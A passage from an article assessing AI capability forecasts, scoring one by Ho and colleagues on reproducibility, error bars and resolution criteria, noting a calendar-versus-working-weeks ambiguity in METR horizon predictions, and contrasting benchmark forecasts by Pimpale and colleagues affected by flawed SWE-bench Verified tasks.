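| Scores relate to an outside measure | Psychology | Partly: they predict METR's horizons well (R² of 0.85), but only on software tasks |
| Held-out testing | Machine learning | Partly: models left out of the fit test the conversion to horizons, not the forecast |
| Reproducible result | Machine learning | No: the printed formula gives 11 calendar weeks or 48 working weeks |
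| Error bars that cover the stated uncertainty | Machine learning | No: the slope's own interval implies a range of about 6 to 64 weeks |
| Publication before the outcome, with a date | Forecasting | Yes |
| Fixed resolution criteria | Forecasting | No: the length of a week is unclear |

The last failure could decide whether the forecast counts as correct. Suppose that in October 2028 METR measures a horizon of 1,920 hours, the value the printed formula predicts. That value is inside the published interval if the interval's weeks are calendar weeks, but far outside it if they are working weeks.

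Ho and colleagues could have avoided the problem by giving a probability that METR will publish a 50% horizon of at least 680 hours by the end of October 2028. They would also have needed a rule for the case where METR publishes only a lower bound, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview.

The forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues have the opposite weakness. They were easy for others to check because they covered three named benchmarks and a set date. But flawed tasks in one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, may have made the predicted score impossible to achieve.
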